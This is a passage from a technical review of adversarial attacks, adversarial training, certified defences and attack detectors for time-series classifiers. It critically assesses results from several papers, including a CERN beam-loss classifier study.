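Pialla and colleagues wanted an attack without the sawtooth patterns that FGSM and BIM produce. Their smooth gradient method (SGM) looks for the perturbation δ that solves

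minimise over δ: −μ · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + α · ‖δ‖₂ + λ · Σᵢ |δᵢ − δᵢ₊₁|

The first term rewards a large change in the network's output probabilities f, the second penalises large perturbations, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring points. On a series of 500 points, the jumps in a sawtooth that alternates between −0.1 and +0.1 add up to 99.8. The jumps in a single hump that rises from 0 to 0.1 and falls back add up to 0.2. Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm, but the third term penalises the sawtooth much more heavily.

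With μ, α and λ all set to 1, SGM changed about as many labels as BIM across the UCR archive and used smaller perturbations on most datasets. SGM's third term smooths the perturbations, which makes them harder to see, but SGM changed fewer labels than the gradient method (GM), which is the same attack without that term.

Pialla and colleagues then doubled each training set by adding an SGM version of every series, and retrained InceptionTime. The attack success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets and stayed the same on the other six. On 72 datasets, the attack no longer changed any predicted label. They conclude that on those datasets "it becomes impossible to successfully perturb InceptionTime".

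That conclusion is too strong, because the paper does not state whether Pialla and colleagues ran SGM again on the retrained networks or reused the adversarial series they had made against the original networks. If they reused the old series, a success rate of zero shows only that those perturbations stopped working, and the retrained networks could be almost as easy to attack as before.

Even if Pialla and colleagues ran SGM again and it found no adversarial examples, some could still exist. SGM penalises perturbations instead of setting a fixed budget for them. Its objective is zero when the input is unchanged, so a perturbation is worthwhile only if the gain from the first term exceeds the two penalties. Once training has made the network less sensitive, the best solution under the same penalties may be to change nothing. An attacker could then lower the penalties, and on Beef and Car,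 Pialla and colleagues found that a smaller α or λ let the attack change more labels. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this problem by searching for a suitable balance for each input.

They also give no clean accuracy for the retrained networks, and a network that assigned every series to the same class would also have an attack success rate of zero. A convincing test would report clean accuracy and run new attacks on each retrained network, using SGM at several penalty settings as well as BIM and PGD, whose jagged perturbations were not part of the training.

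### Attacks outside the training

Han measured how well training against PGD protects a network from other attacks. Han trained InceptionTime on the UCR archive and an 18-layer ResNet on some of its datasets. The tests used a budget of 0.1 and six attacks, including GM, Carlini–Wagner and SWAP, which is designed to make the second most likely label slightly more likely than the first.

| Attack | InceptionTime, undefended | InceptionTime, trained | ResNet, undefended | ResNet, trained |
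|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.486 | 0.579 | 0.500 | 0.648 |
| BIM | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.492 | 0.642 |
| PGD | 0.437 | 0.538 | 0.495 | 0.643 |
| GM | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.491 | 0.641 |
| SWAP | 0.463 | 0.509 | 0.592 | 0.736 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.446 | 0.520 | 0.489 | 0.638 |

The InceptionTime results fit Han's remark that adversarial training protects poorly against unfamiliar attacks. Robust accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points under PGD and its close relatives FGSM and BIM, but by only 5 to 8 points under the other three attacks. The ResNet results do not fit, since robust accuracy rose by 14 to 15 points under every attack. Small differences should also be read with caution, because the trained InceptionTime scored 4 points higher under BIM than under PGD, though the two attacks are nearly the same here.

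Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 0.823 to 0.807 for InceptionTime and from 0.807 to 0.800 for the ResNet. However, the trained InceptionTime was still quite vulnerable, and PGD cut its accuracy by a third, from 0.807 to 0.538.

All six attacks kept every point within 0.1 of its original value, so they differ more in how they search than in what they may change. Stretching or shifting a series in time is a harder test. Moving the spike in the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 one step earlier gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. This changes two points by 1, far more than the 0.1 limit, but the DTW distance is zero because DTW can line up the spikes.

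Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, built an attack around this gap. DTW compares two series along an alignment path, a list of which point in one series corresponds to which point in the other, and chooses the path with the smallest total difference. Finding that path at every step of an attack would be slow. Belkhouja and colleagues instead pick a path P at random, keep it fixed, and minimise

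label loss + α₁ · dist_P(x, x′) − α₂ · dist_diag(x, x′)

The label loss falls as the network's output moves towards the attacker's chosen label. The second term keeps the attacked series x′ close to x along the chosen path, which also keeps the DTW distance small because DTW uses the path with the smallest distance. The third term increases the distance between x′ and x when their points are compared in the original order, which steers the attack towards series that an ℓp-bounded attack would not reach.

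The attack generated these series without access to the target networks, some of which had been trained on FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner examples. It still succeeded in most cases on five datasets with several channels. Its success without the defended networks' gradients is good evidence that ℓp-based training leaves gaps.

Belkhouja and colleagues also trained networks on their own DTW examples, and found that FGSM and PGD then failed to fool these networks on almost every dataset. That result is weaker because they tested with series that had fooled the original network. As with the tests by Sarkar and colleagues, a new attack on the trained network might succeed more often.

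### Can attacked series carry wrong labels?

Adversarial training gives every attacked series its original label. If an attack changes a series so much that it belongs to another class, training on the original label teaches the network to misclassify it. Belkhouja and colleagues argue that ℓp-bounded attacks can change a time series' true class, and that DTW-bounded attacks are less likely to do so.

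Their main evidence comes from WISDM, a dataset of human activities recorded with phone sensors. Some series from different classes were within an ℓ2 distance of 2, but FGSM and PGD needed a perturbation budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. The perturbations could therefore be as large as the distance between series from different classes.

This makes wrong labels possible but does not prove that they occur. A perturbation of size 2 can point in many directions, and only some of them lead towards another class. Two series from different classes may also be close because one was already mislabelled, or because the activities are hard to tell apart in a short recording. A stronger test would be to have people who know the data label the attacked series.

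Belkhouja and colleagues also point out that each ℓ2-based training method lowered clean accuracy on at least one dataset, while training on DTW examples raised it from 70% to 75% on Heartbeat. Wrong labels could cause such losses, but so could the loss of small, useful clues described above. Ismail Fawaz discusses a third explanation from image research, which is that attacked and clean examples have different statistics and interfere with each other inside the network. AdvProp, which Ismail Fawaz adapted to time series, therefore normalises the two groups separately during training. The drop in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

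A theorem in the same paper also weakens the argument for DTW. DTW can choose the diagonal path, which matches points one to one in order, so for the same limit it allows every series that the Euclidean distance allows, including any with wrong labels, and more. DTW can therefore reduce the problem only if the attack works with a tighter limit, or if the attack tends to pick series that are less likely to have wrong labels. The theorem does not support the first possibility, but figures in the paper do, because they suggest that DTW separates the classes better on one dataset.

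### Training with a distance made for time series

The same group put an alignment distance directly into the min-max objective. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, call their method RO-TS. It uses the global alignment kernel, or GAK. DTW keeps only the best path, while GAK adds up contributions from all of them:

k(x, z) = Σ over all paths P of exp(−dist_P(x, z) / ν)

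Paths that align the series well contribute most. The corresponding distance is −ν · log k, which approaches DTW as ν goes to zero. Unlike DTW, it changes smoothly as the series changes, so training can use its gradient. RO-TS replaces the fixed budget with a penalty:

minimise over θ, maximise over δ: (1/N) · Σᵢ [ J(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · log k(xᵢ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ]

The attacker gains by raising the loss, but pays for moving the series further away as GAK measures it.

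Computing GAK exactly takes time proportional to the square of the series' length, and training would repeat this computation at every step. RO-TS instead samples some of the alignment paths and keeps a running average of their contributions, which takes time proportional to the length. It also reduces the computation needed for the attack by storing one perturbation per training series and improving it by a single step whenever that series comes up, whereas standard adversarial training makes each perturbation from scratch. The stored perturbations can therefore adapt as the network changes, unlike a set of attacked series generated only once.

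Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the training procedure converges under certain assumptions about the loss, but the proof gives no bound on what an attacker can do to the trained network. On most datasets they tried, training settled within about 150 steps.

The RO-TS paper reports tests on UCR and multichannel datasets, using a small convolutional network and averaging over ten runs. In most cases, the RO-TS networks were more accurate under FGSM, PGD and random Gaussian noise than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. The paper shows these results only in graphs. It is surprising that networks trained on PGD examples resisted PGD less well than RO-TS networks. The choice of distance could explain this, but so could weak training of the comparison networks.

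A second comparison is more informative because it changes only the distance. Belkhouja and colleagues ran RO-TS with GAK and with Euclidean distance. GAK did clearly better on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about equally well on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWR. An alignment distance therefore seems to help on some datasets and make little difference on others. The experiments did not include the Carlini–Wagner attack or one that warps time, although resistance to warping is the benefit one would most expect from this kind of training.

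### Adversarial training at CERN

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, a 2026 CERN study, also applied adversarial training to its beam-loss classifier. Particles that stray from the collider's beam can damage equipment or heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. Bent crystals guide these particles into an absorber, but only when the crystals are at almost exactly the right angle.

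Operators find that angle by rotating a crystal while two monitors record radiation from lost particles. When the crystal guides particles correctly, which physicists call channeling, losses near the crystal usually fall and losses at the absorber rise to a sharp peak. The classifier, a convolutional network, labels each window of the two signals as channeling, no channeling, or a partial well, which is a weaker and unwanted effect. Experts had labelled 1,689 windows for an earlier project, and the robustness tests used 296 of them.

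The threat model describes plausible noise at its worst, and does not assume a malicious attacker. Changes in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each one separately. The study therefore builds the perturbation at time t in channel c from two parts:

δ(t, c) = a · u(t) + b · v(t, c), with u and v between −1 and 1

Both channels share the part u, while v differs between them. The limits a and b are in units of each channel's standard deviation within the window. The CERN team used ordinary readings to choose a = 0.10 and b = 0.02 as cautious upper limits on realistic noise, so a measurement can move by at most 0.12 standard deviations.

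The team fine-tuned the existing network on PGD examples, which it regenerated as the network changed. The team reports that this gave better clean and robust accuracy than full adversarial training, but the paper does not include that comparison.

| Limits (a, b) | Original network | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.4 |
| 0.05, 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 | 4.7 |
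| 0.10, 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 | 6.8 |
| 0.20, 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 | 18.6 |

The paper's headline figure of "18.6%" is a gain in percentage points at the largest limits, which were twice what the team considered realistic. At the realistic limits, the gain was 6.8 points, or 20 more windows out of 296. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, or one window. The team suggests that the attacked series acted as extra training data. This is plausible for such a small dataset, but one window is too little evidence of an improvement.

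This is stronger evidence than the tests with ready-made series, because the attacks passed through the system's own scaling and padding and stayed within a measured noise level. However, it comes from one network and mainly one attack, PGD. After fine-tuning, PGD could still change the prediction for about 14% of windows within the realistic limits and 42% within the largest.

The operators look for a trend in the labels as the window moves along the scan, so one wrong label may be harmless. A run of wrong labels, however, could hide the correct angle and force a new scan, or make a poor angle look right and stop the scan too early. The CERN team therefore searched for one perturbation that would mislead the classifier on many neighbouring windows. Because the windows overlap, the perturbation had to change each measurement by the same amount in every window that contained it.

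The team tried this on one recording, targeting windows 190 to 205. The perturbation smoothly lowered the probability of channeling across the region and changed the predictions to partial well, while the rest of the recording looked the same. This single example shows that such runs of errors are possible, but not how common they are. Fine-tuning should make them harder to cause, since the perturbation must mislead all sixteen windows. The size of that benefit is unknown because the paper does not say whether the team attacked the original network or the fine-tuned one.

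## Why does adversarial training give no formal guarantee, and what would?

Adversarial training does not prove that an attacker cannot change a prediction. PGD only approximates the inner maximum in the training objective, the outer minimum covers only the training series, and the budget excludes many changes that an attacker could make. Certified defences do give proofs, but on time series the proofs have mostly covered small changes, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy.

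### An attack gives only an upper bound

A test counts a series as robust when the attack finds no adversarial example for it. The series may still have one that the attack missed, so

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Measured robust accuracy can depend on which implementation of an attack is used. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports that CERN's undefended network had a robust accuracy of 0.794 under PGD from one software library and 0.838 under PGD with the same settings from another, a difference of 13 windows out of 296. Both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, so the lower one is closer to it. The CERN team calls its robust accuracy an optimistic estimate.

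The gap can be much larger. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) retested several image defences with an attack that needs no gradients. The attack compares the loss at pairs of points a short distance apart and uses the differences to choose a direction. One defence fell from 75% robust accuracy to 0%, and another from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was originally reported at 47%, and the new result was only "below 47%". Adversarial training therefore held up much better than the other defences, but this result is still only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

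The same problem affects training. Uesato and colleagues point out that a network can lower its loss on PGD examples by masking its gradients instead of becoming robust, and that the training objective does not distinguish between the two.

### A margin with a cliff

Suppose that an attacker can change one measurement by δ, up to a budget of ε = 0.5. The margin m is the true label's score minus the highest other score, so the classifier is correct while m is positive. Let the margin be

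m(δ) = 1 for |δ| ≤ 0.4

m(δ) = 1 − 30 · (|δ| − 0.4) for 0.4 < |δ| ≤ 0.5

The margin stays at 1 over most of the range, then falls steeply to −2 at the edge of the budget. Any change larger than about 0.433 causes an error, so the series is not robust at ε = 0.5.

The gradient is zero on the flat part. FGSM starts there, at δ = 0, so it never moves. PGD starts at a random point and has an 80% chance of landing on the flat part, where it doesn't move either. If it lands on the slope, it follows the gradient down and finds an error. Ten independent starts all miss the slope with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If 1,000 test series all had this margin, a test with ten starts would count about 107 of them as robust, although none are.

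More restarts would soon solve the problem here, but they help less when the attacker can change many points. If the margin fell only when ten measurements had all moved by more than 0.4, a random start would land on the slope with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Adversarial training could correct the slope when only one measurement matters, because a fifth of random starts would land on it, but with ten measurements they almost never would.

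### New series and larger changes

Even computing the inner maximum exactly would not guarantee robustness on new series. The training objective averages the loss over N training series, so a low value limits the errors near those series. A new series usually differs from every training series by more than ε at some time point, so it lies outside the regions that training covered. Robust accuracy on a test set can show that the protection carries over on average, but it does not prove that any particular new series is protected.

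Adversarial training also targets only changes within its budget. Training at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 does not constrain how the network responds to a change of 0.11 or a small shift in time. Networks often resist changes slightly beyond the training budget, but the objective does not ensure this, so it has to be measured.

A guarantee therefore has to apply to the series that the classifier receives and cover every change in a stated set. Testing every change is impossible. Even testing only the largest increase and the largest decrease at each point of a 166-point series would mean trying 2¹⁶⁶ combinations, or about 10⁵⁰.

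### Proofs from bounds on the network

One way to cover all the changes at once is to work with ranges of values. The four-point classifier from the first section has a score of 0.1 and weights of 0.5 in magnitude. If every measurement can move by 0.04, the score can move by at most 4 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.08, so it stays between 0.02 and 0.18. This proves that the label cannot change. At ε = 0.1, the range is −0.1 to 0.3, which includes negative scores. The label is therefore not proven to stay the same, and FGSM does find an adversarial example.

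Interval bound propagation applies this calculation to a deep network one layer at a time. The ranges are valid but often too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if two units both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −2ε to 2ε. This extra width accumulates over the layers, so the method may fail to certify a robust series. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that such methods support only some network designs and need more computing time and memory as the model grows.

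Exact verification determines whether an adversarial example exists, so it avoids false refusals. This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put the practical limit at about 100,000 activations, the values a network computes between input and output. Verification tools have improved since then, but the CERN classifier's two convolutional layers alone output about 262,000 values for each window.

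The CERN team considered formal verification, but the system's scaling of each window was another obstacle. The scaling involves a variance, a square root and a division, all of which depend on the attacked input, so a verification tool needs special rules to bound them. The team could export the whole system in a standard file format, but this did not ensure that a tool could verify it, so they relied on attacks instead of verification.

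### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. It turns an existing classifier f into a new one, g, by a vote:

1. Make many copies of the series x.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every measurement in every copy.
3. Classify each copy with f.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

In the ideal case of infinitely many copies, let p be the share of votes for the winning label, A. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is above one half, g returns A for every series within an ℓ2 distance of

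R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here R is the certified radius, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.51.

The proof asks how much a change could reduce A's share of the votes. Changing the series by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The only known fact about f is that it gave label A to a share p of the original cloud. The worst classifier consistent with this fact has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the cloud then loses A's votes as fast as possible. After a change of size d, A still gets at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the votes. For the example above:

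| Size of the change (ℓ2) | Smallest possible vote share for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 61% |
| 0.51 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 41% |

The argument holds for any attack and any f, so f can be a network of any design and can include the scaling and padding in front of it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

For the series with the cliff, adding noise exposes errors that the gradient does not show. Suppose the classifier also errs on every change larger than 0.5. With σ = 0.4, about 72% of the noisy copies stay within the safe range of 0.433, which gives a certified radius of about 0.23. Smoothing therefore does not certify the series at 0.5. The radius is conservative, because it would take a change of about 0.42 to alter the vote.

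With more than two labels, a more general formula can give a larger radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. Replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the simpler formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the simpler formula gives no useful radius if the winner has half the votes or fewer. The general formula still can. For example, if the winner has 45%, the runner-up has 20% and σ is 0.4, it certifies a radius of about 0.14.

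### The confidence bound

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a finite number of copies. A lucky sample could make the estimate, and therefore the radius, too large. To limit this risk, the defender replaces p with a lower confidence bound, chosen so that the true p falls below it with probability at most α. If 900 of 1,000 copies get label A and α is 0.001, the bound is about 0.87, and the radius falls from 0.51 to about 0.45. Each certificate is then a proof with at most a 0.1% chance of being based on an overestimate of p.

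The number of copies also limits the radius. If all N copies get the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/N). At α = 0.001, the radius can be at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports a limit of about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, the usual number in image research.

More noise raises this limit but makes the series harder to classify. In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, a network with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of clean images correctly. It labelled 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, a share called certified accuracy. With σ = 1, which they used to certify a radius of 3, accuracy on clean images was 44% and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%.

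Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. When both use the same model, norm and budget, the true value lies between them, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports scores under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy. This gap is not a reliable measure of the uncertainty in robust accuracy, because the attack score excluded inputs that the model had already misclassified, while the certified score included them, and the attack used an ℓ∞ limit instead of an ℓ2 limit.

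### Certified labels can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every series the same label gets a certificate for all of them. An attacked series can also get a certificate for its wrong label, as Cullen and colleagues stress, so a large certified radius is no evidence that a series is clean.

The certificate is still useful if the defender knows the attacker's limit. Suppose a received series has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker can move a series by at most 0.3. The original series then lies within the certified region, so it would have received the same label, although that label may be wrong for both. Cullen and colleagues also advise against showing certificates to untrusted users, because a certificate reveals where an attacker need not search.

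The average certified radius, a common summary of these results, can therefore be misleading. Sun and colleagues count misclassified inputs as having a radius of zero, but even this version can give a useless classifier a high score. They consider a dataset with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same label. The other correctly labels 90% of each input's noisy copies, so its vote is nearly always right.

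| Copies per input | Average radius, always the same label | Average radius, right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless classifier scores higher with 50 or 200 copies, but lower with 100. Because its votes are unanimous, its radii on half the inputs are large enough to make up for the zeros on the other half. Certified accuracy at several radii would show the difference between the classifiers.

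### One network with several masks

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested randomized smoothing on six UCR datasets. They wanted more unanimous votes, since a larger p gives a larger radius. Averaging the outputs of several networks is a known way to achieve this, but training five networks takes about five times as long as training one. They therefore trained one network to produce five different outputs.

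Training adds Gaussian noise to each series and then sets about 10% of the time points to zero, using a new random mask each time. Prediction uses five masks, drawn once and kept for every series. To classify a series, 1,000 noisy copies of it vote on the label. Each copy goes through the network once under each mask, and the average of the five outputs decides its vote. Because the masks stay fixed, the same noisy copy always gets the same vote.

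Averaging helps by reducing the spread of the margin across noisy copies. If the margin is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the correct label gets a share Φ(μ/s) of the votes, and the two-class formula gives a radius of σμ/s. Reducing s by a fifth would increase the radius by a quarter. However, if the mean favours a wrong label, reducing the spread increases that label's share of the votes.

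Each cell in the table gives InceptionTime's average certified radius and its accuracy without an attack, at σ = 0.4. The masks used here hide longer stretches of the series; a second version hides scattered points.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, five masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243, 59.5% | 0.361, 61.7% | 0.540, 60.4% |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902, 99.7% | 0.912, 99.7% | 0.776, 91.0% |
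| CBF | 0.979, 100% | 0.981, 100% | 0.979, 100% |
| CricketX | 0.814, 83.1% | 0.862, 84.6% | 0.874, 81.5% |
| CricketY | 0.776, 83.6% | 0.806, 82.8% | 0.786, 80.5% |
| CricketZ | 0.825, 83.1% | 0.836, 84.6% | 0.855, 83.8% |

The masks more than doubled the average radius on ChlorineConcentration with almost the same accuracy. They made little difference on four other datasets and made results worse on SyntheticControl. On CBF, the average radius had almost no room to increase because it was already close to the limit of 2.5σ. Dong and colleagues also found that masks worked less well with a network that has a recurrent part, which they attribute to the network's sensitivity to missing values.

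The large gain on ChlorineConcentration looks less impressive beside the results at other noise levels:

| Noise σ | One network | One network, five masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.144, 82.1% | 0.146, 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.188, 74.6% | 0.257, 70.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.243, 59.5% | 0.540, 60.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.816, 56.1% | 1.156, 56.2% |
| 1.6 | 3.228, 54.8% | 3.752, 54.5% |

The largest of the dataset's three classes contains 2,307 of its 4,307 series, or 53.6%. A classifier that always predicted this class would be about as accurate as the networks at σ = 1.6 and would have an even larger average radius. The large radii in the bottom row therefore probably come from networks that give nearly every series the same label. Even at σ = 0.4, accuracy is only about 7 percentage points above the constant classifier's.

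The averages also appear to include certificates for wrong labels. At σ = 1.6, the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify is about 4. If misclassified series counted as zero, an accuracy of 54.5% would limit the average to about 2.2, but the reported average is 3.752. The rise from 0.243 to 0.540 could therefore reflect more unanimous votes for wrong labels as well as right ones. The paper's curves of certified accuracy are better evidence for the masks. On ChlorineConcentration, certified accuracy fell more slowly as the radius grew when Dong and colleagues used masks than when they used one network without them.

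They also attacked the networks with PGD under an ℓ2 limit, again at σ = 0.4. The table gives attack success rates.

| Dataset and ℓ2 limit | Undefended | One smoothed network | Five networks | One network, five masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| ChlorineConcentration, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| CricketX, 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
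| CricketX, 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

An average radius of 0.540 does not protect every series up to 0.540, because PGD with a limit of 0.25 still had a 26% success rate. If this rate is the share of correctly labelled series that the attack made wrong, about 45% of all the ChlorineConcentration series stayed correct, whereas the constant classifier would keep 53.6% correct under any attack. On CricketX, smoothing roughly halved the success rate at both limits without any masks. This result is more convincing because CricketX has twelve classes and accuracy stayed above 80%. However, the paper does not mention averaging gradients over noisy copies, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

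### An ℓ2 radius against an ℓ∞ budget

Most attacks on time series use an ℓ∞ budget, while Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 distance. A change of ε at each of n points has an ℓ2 norm of ε√n. ChlorineConcentration series have 166 points, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.1 × √166, or about 1.29. A certified radius of 0.540 is less than half of that, and guarantees protection only up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.04.

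At σ = 0.4, a vote among 1,000 copies can certify a distance of at most about 1.0, which is short of 1.29. Certifying 1.29 would take about 11,000 copies, all given the same label. Raising σ to 0.8 makes it possible to certify 1.29, but accuracy on this dataset then falls to about 56%.

CricketX is more promising. Its series have 300 points, so the same budget of 0.1 allows an ℓ2 change of about 1.73. With σ = 1.6, a single smoothed network had an average radius of 2.078 and an accuracy of 78.5%, which it could not reach by always predicting the same one of the twelve classes. Some series may therefore have useful certificates at this budget, but the number cannot be determined from the average radius, which can include large radii for wrong labels.

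The gap grows with the length of the series. The CERN team considered changes of up to 0.12 standard deviations per measurement realistic. A full window has 630 measurements in each of two channels, so the certificate would need a radius of about 4.3. That radius covers every change the CERN noise model allows, but also many that it excludes, such as putting the entire change into one measurement.

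### A certificate for time warping

An ℓ2 radius is also a poor fit for shifts in time. In the earlier example of a spike that moves by one step, the ℓ2 distance is 1.41 and the DTW distance is zero. Belkhouja and Doppa instead certify against limited changes in statistical features. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for DTW distance that applies to anomaly detectors, which score each window and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

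Their method adds noise to many copies of a window, takes the median of the anomaly scores, and finds an ℓ2 radius r within which the decision cannot change. It then converts r into a DTW radius e using an envelope around the series, formed by the highest and lowest values within a few time steps of each point. The Keogh lower bound measures how far another series lies outside this envelope, and it never exceeds the DTW distance when DTW can shift points only by those few steps. If every series outside the ℓ2 ball of radius r has a Keogh bound of at least e, then every series within a DTW distance of e lies inside the ball.

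At each point, the slack is the furthest that the series can move without leaving the envelope. Let R be the square root of the summed squared slacks, and M the largest slack. The published formula gives a DTW radius of zero if r is at most R, and otherwise

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

The proof wrongly assumes that the smallest Keogh bound always occurs when only one point leaves the envelope. For example, if two points each have a slack of 1 and r is 2, the published formula gives 0.73. Moving both points by 1.41 also changes the series by 2, but each then lies only 0.41 outside the envelope, so the Keogh bound is 0.59. In general, the smallest value is r − R, which is never larger than the published value. The published radii might still be correct, because the true DTW distance can exceed the Keogh bound, but this proof does not establish them. The share of windows with a certificate is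 unaffected, since both formulas give zero unless r exceeds R.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the share of decisions with certificates ranged from 10.56% to 99.86% at σ = 0.5, with average published radii from 0.011 to 0.351. The highest share came from a credit card fraud detector that had become almost useless. Its F1-score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are right, fell from 0.192 to 0.003.

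Liu and colleagues also attacked four datasets with DTW-based perturbations. On one of them, the F1-score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with an ordinary ℓ2-certified defence and 0.948 with their defence. The attack's budget was larger than the average certified radius, so these scores are mostly measurements, not guarantees. The advantage over the ℓ2 defence probably comes from other parts of the method, such as the use of the median. The conversion to a DTW certificate cannot explain it, because every series that the certificate covers lies inside the ℓ2 ball.

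Liu and colleagues leave classification to future research. The conversion needs only an ℓ2 radius, so it could also start from a smoothed classifier, but the certified radius r would have to exceed R. On a series of 166 points with a slack of 0.1 at every point, R is already 1.29, which is larger than any radius that can be certified with 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.4.

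## Can attacked series be recognised as anomalies?

When a detector flags a series as attacked, the system can refuse to classify it, request a new measurement or alert a person. Developers can add a detector to a finished model. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an advantage over adversarial training, which requires heavy computation.

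Some detectors learn from both clean and attacked series, like an ordinary two-class classifier. Anomaly detectors learn only what clean series look like and flag anything unusual. They need no attacked examples, so in principle they can catch new attacks. But they can also flag series that are unusual for other reasons, such as a loose electrode, a worn bearing or a rare disease.

Published detectors recognise FGSM and BIM attacks well on many datasets. They do much worse when the attacker preserves the local shape of the series. If attacks are rare, nearly all of the detectors' alarms will be false.

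### Two measures of irregularity

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) presents what appears to be the earliest detector of this kind for time series classifiers, built against FGSM and BIM. The detector describes each series by how irregular it is, since the jagged perturbations from these attacks tend to make a smooth series less regular. Kim and colleagues give the formulas for its two main measures.

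**Sample entropy** measures how often a pattern that repeats keeps repeating. Take every pair of stretches of w consecutive points, and count the pairs in which corresponding points always differ by less than a tolerance r. Call this count B. Then count the matching pairs among stretches of w + 1 points, and call this count A. The sample entropy is

SE = −log(A / B)

In a smooth series, two stretches that match for w points usually match at the next point too, so A/B is close to 1 and the sample entropy is close to zero. The usual tolerance for a match is 0.2 times the series' standard deviation, or 0.2 on a scaled series. With the most common budget, 0.1, an attacker can move one of two equal measurements up and the other down, which puts them 0.2 apart and is just enough to break many matches. In one example from Kim and colleagues, BIM raised the sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30. If they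 used natural logarithms, the share of matching pairs that still matched one step later fell from about 92% to 74%.

**Detrended fluctuation analysis** (DFA) measures how far a series strays from its local trends. It starts with a running total of the deviations from the mean:

X(t) = (x₁ − x̄) + … + (xₜ − x̄)

It then cuts the running total into windows of w points and fits a straight line L(t) in each. The fluctuation is the typical distance from these lines:

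F(w) = √((1/n) · Σₜ (X(t) − L(t))²)

For example, if the deviations in a window of three points are 1, 1 and 1, the running total rises by 1 at each step. A straight line fits it exactly, so the window adds nothing to the fluctuation. If the deviations are 1, −1 and 1, the running total, starting from zero, is 1, 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is flat at two thirds, and the typical distance of the running total from that line is about 0.47.

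A one-class support vector machine (SVM) then draws a boundary around most of the clean training series, using the measures as coordinates, and flags any series that falls outside. The developer chooses in advance what share of the training series to leave outside the boundary. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, a 2023 follow-up by Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, reports a share of 10%. At that setting, about 10% of new clean series will cause false alarms if they resemble the training series.

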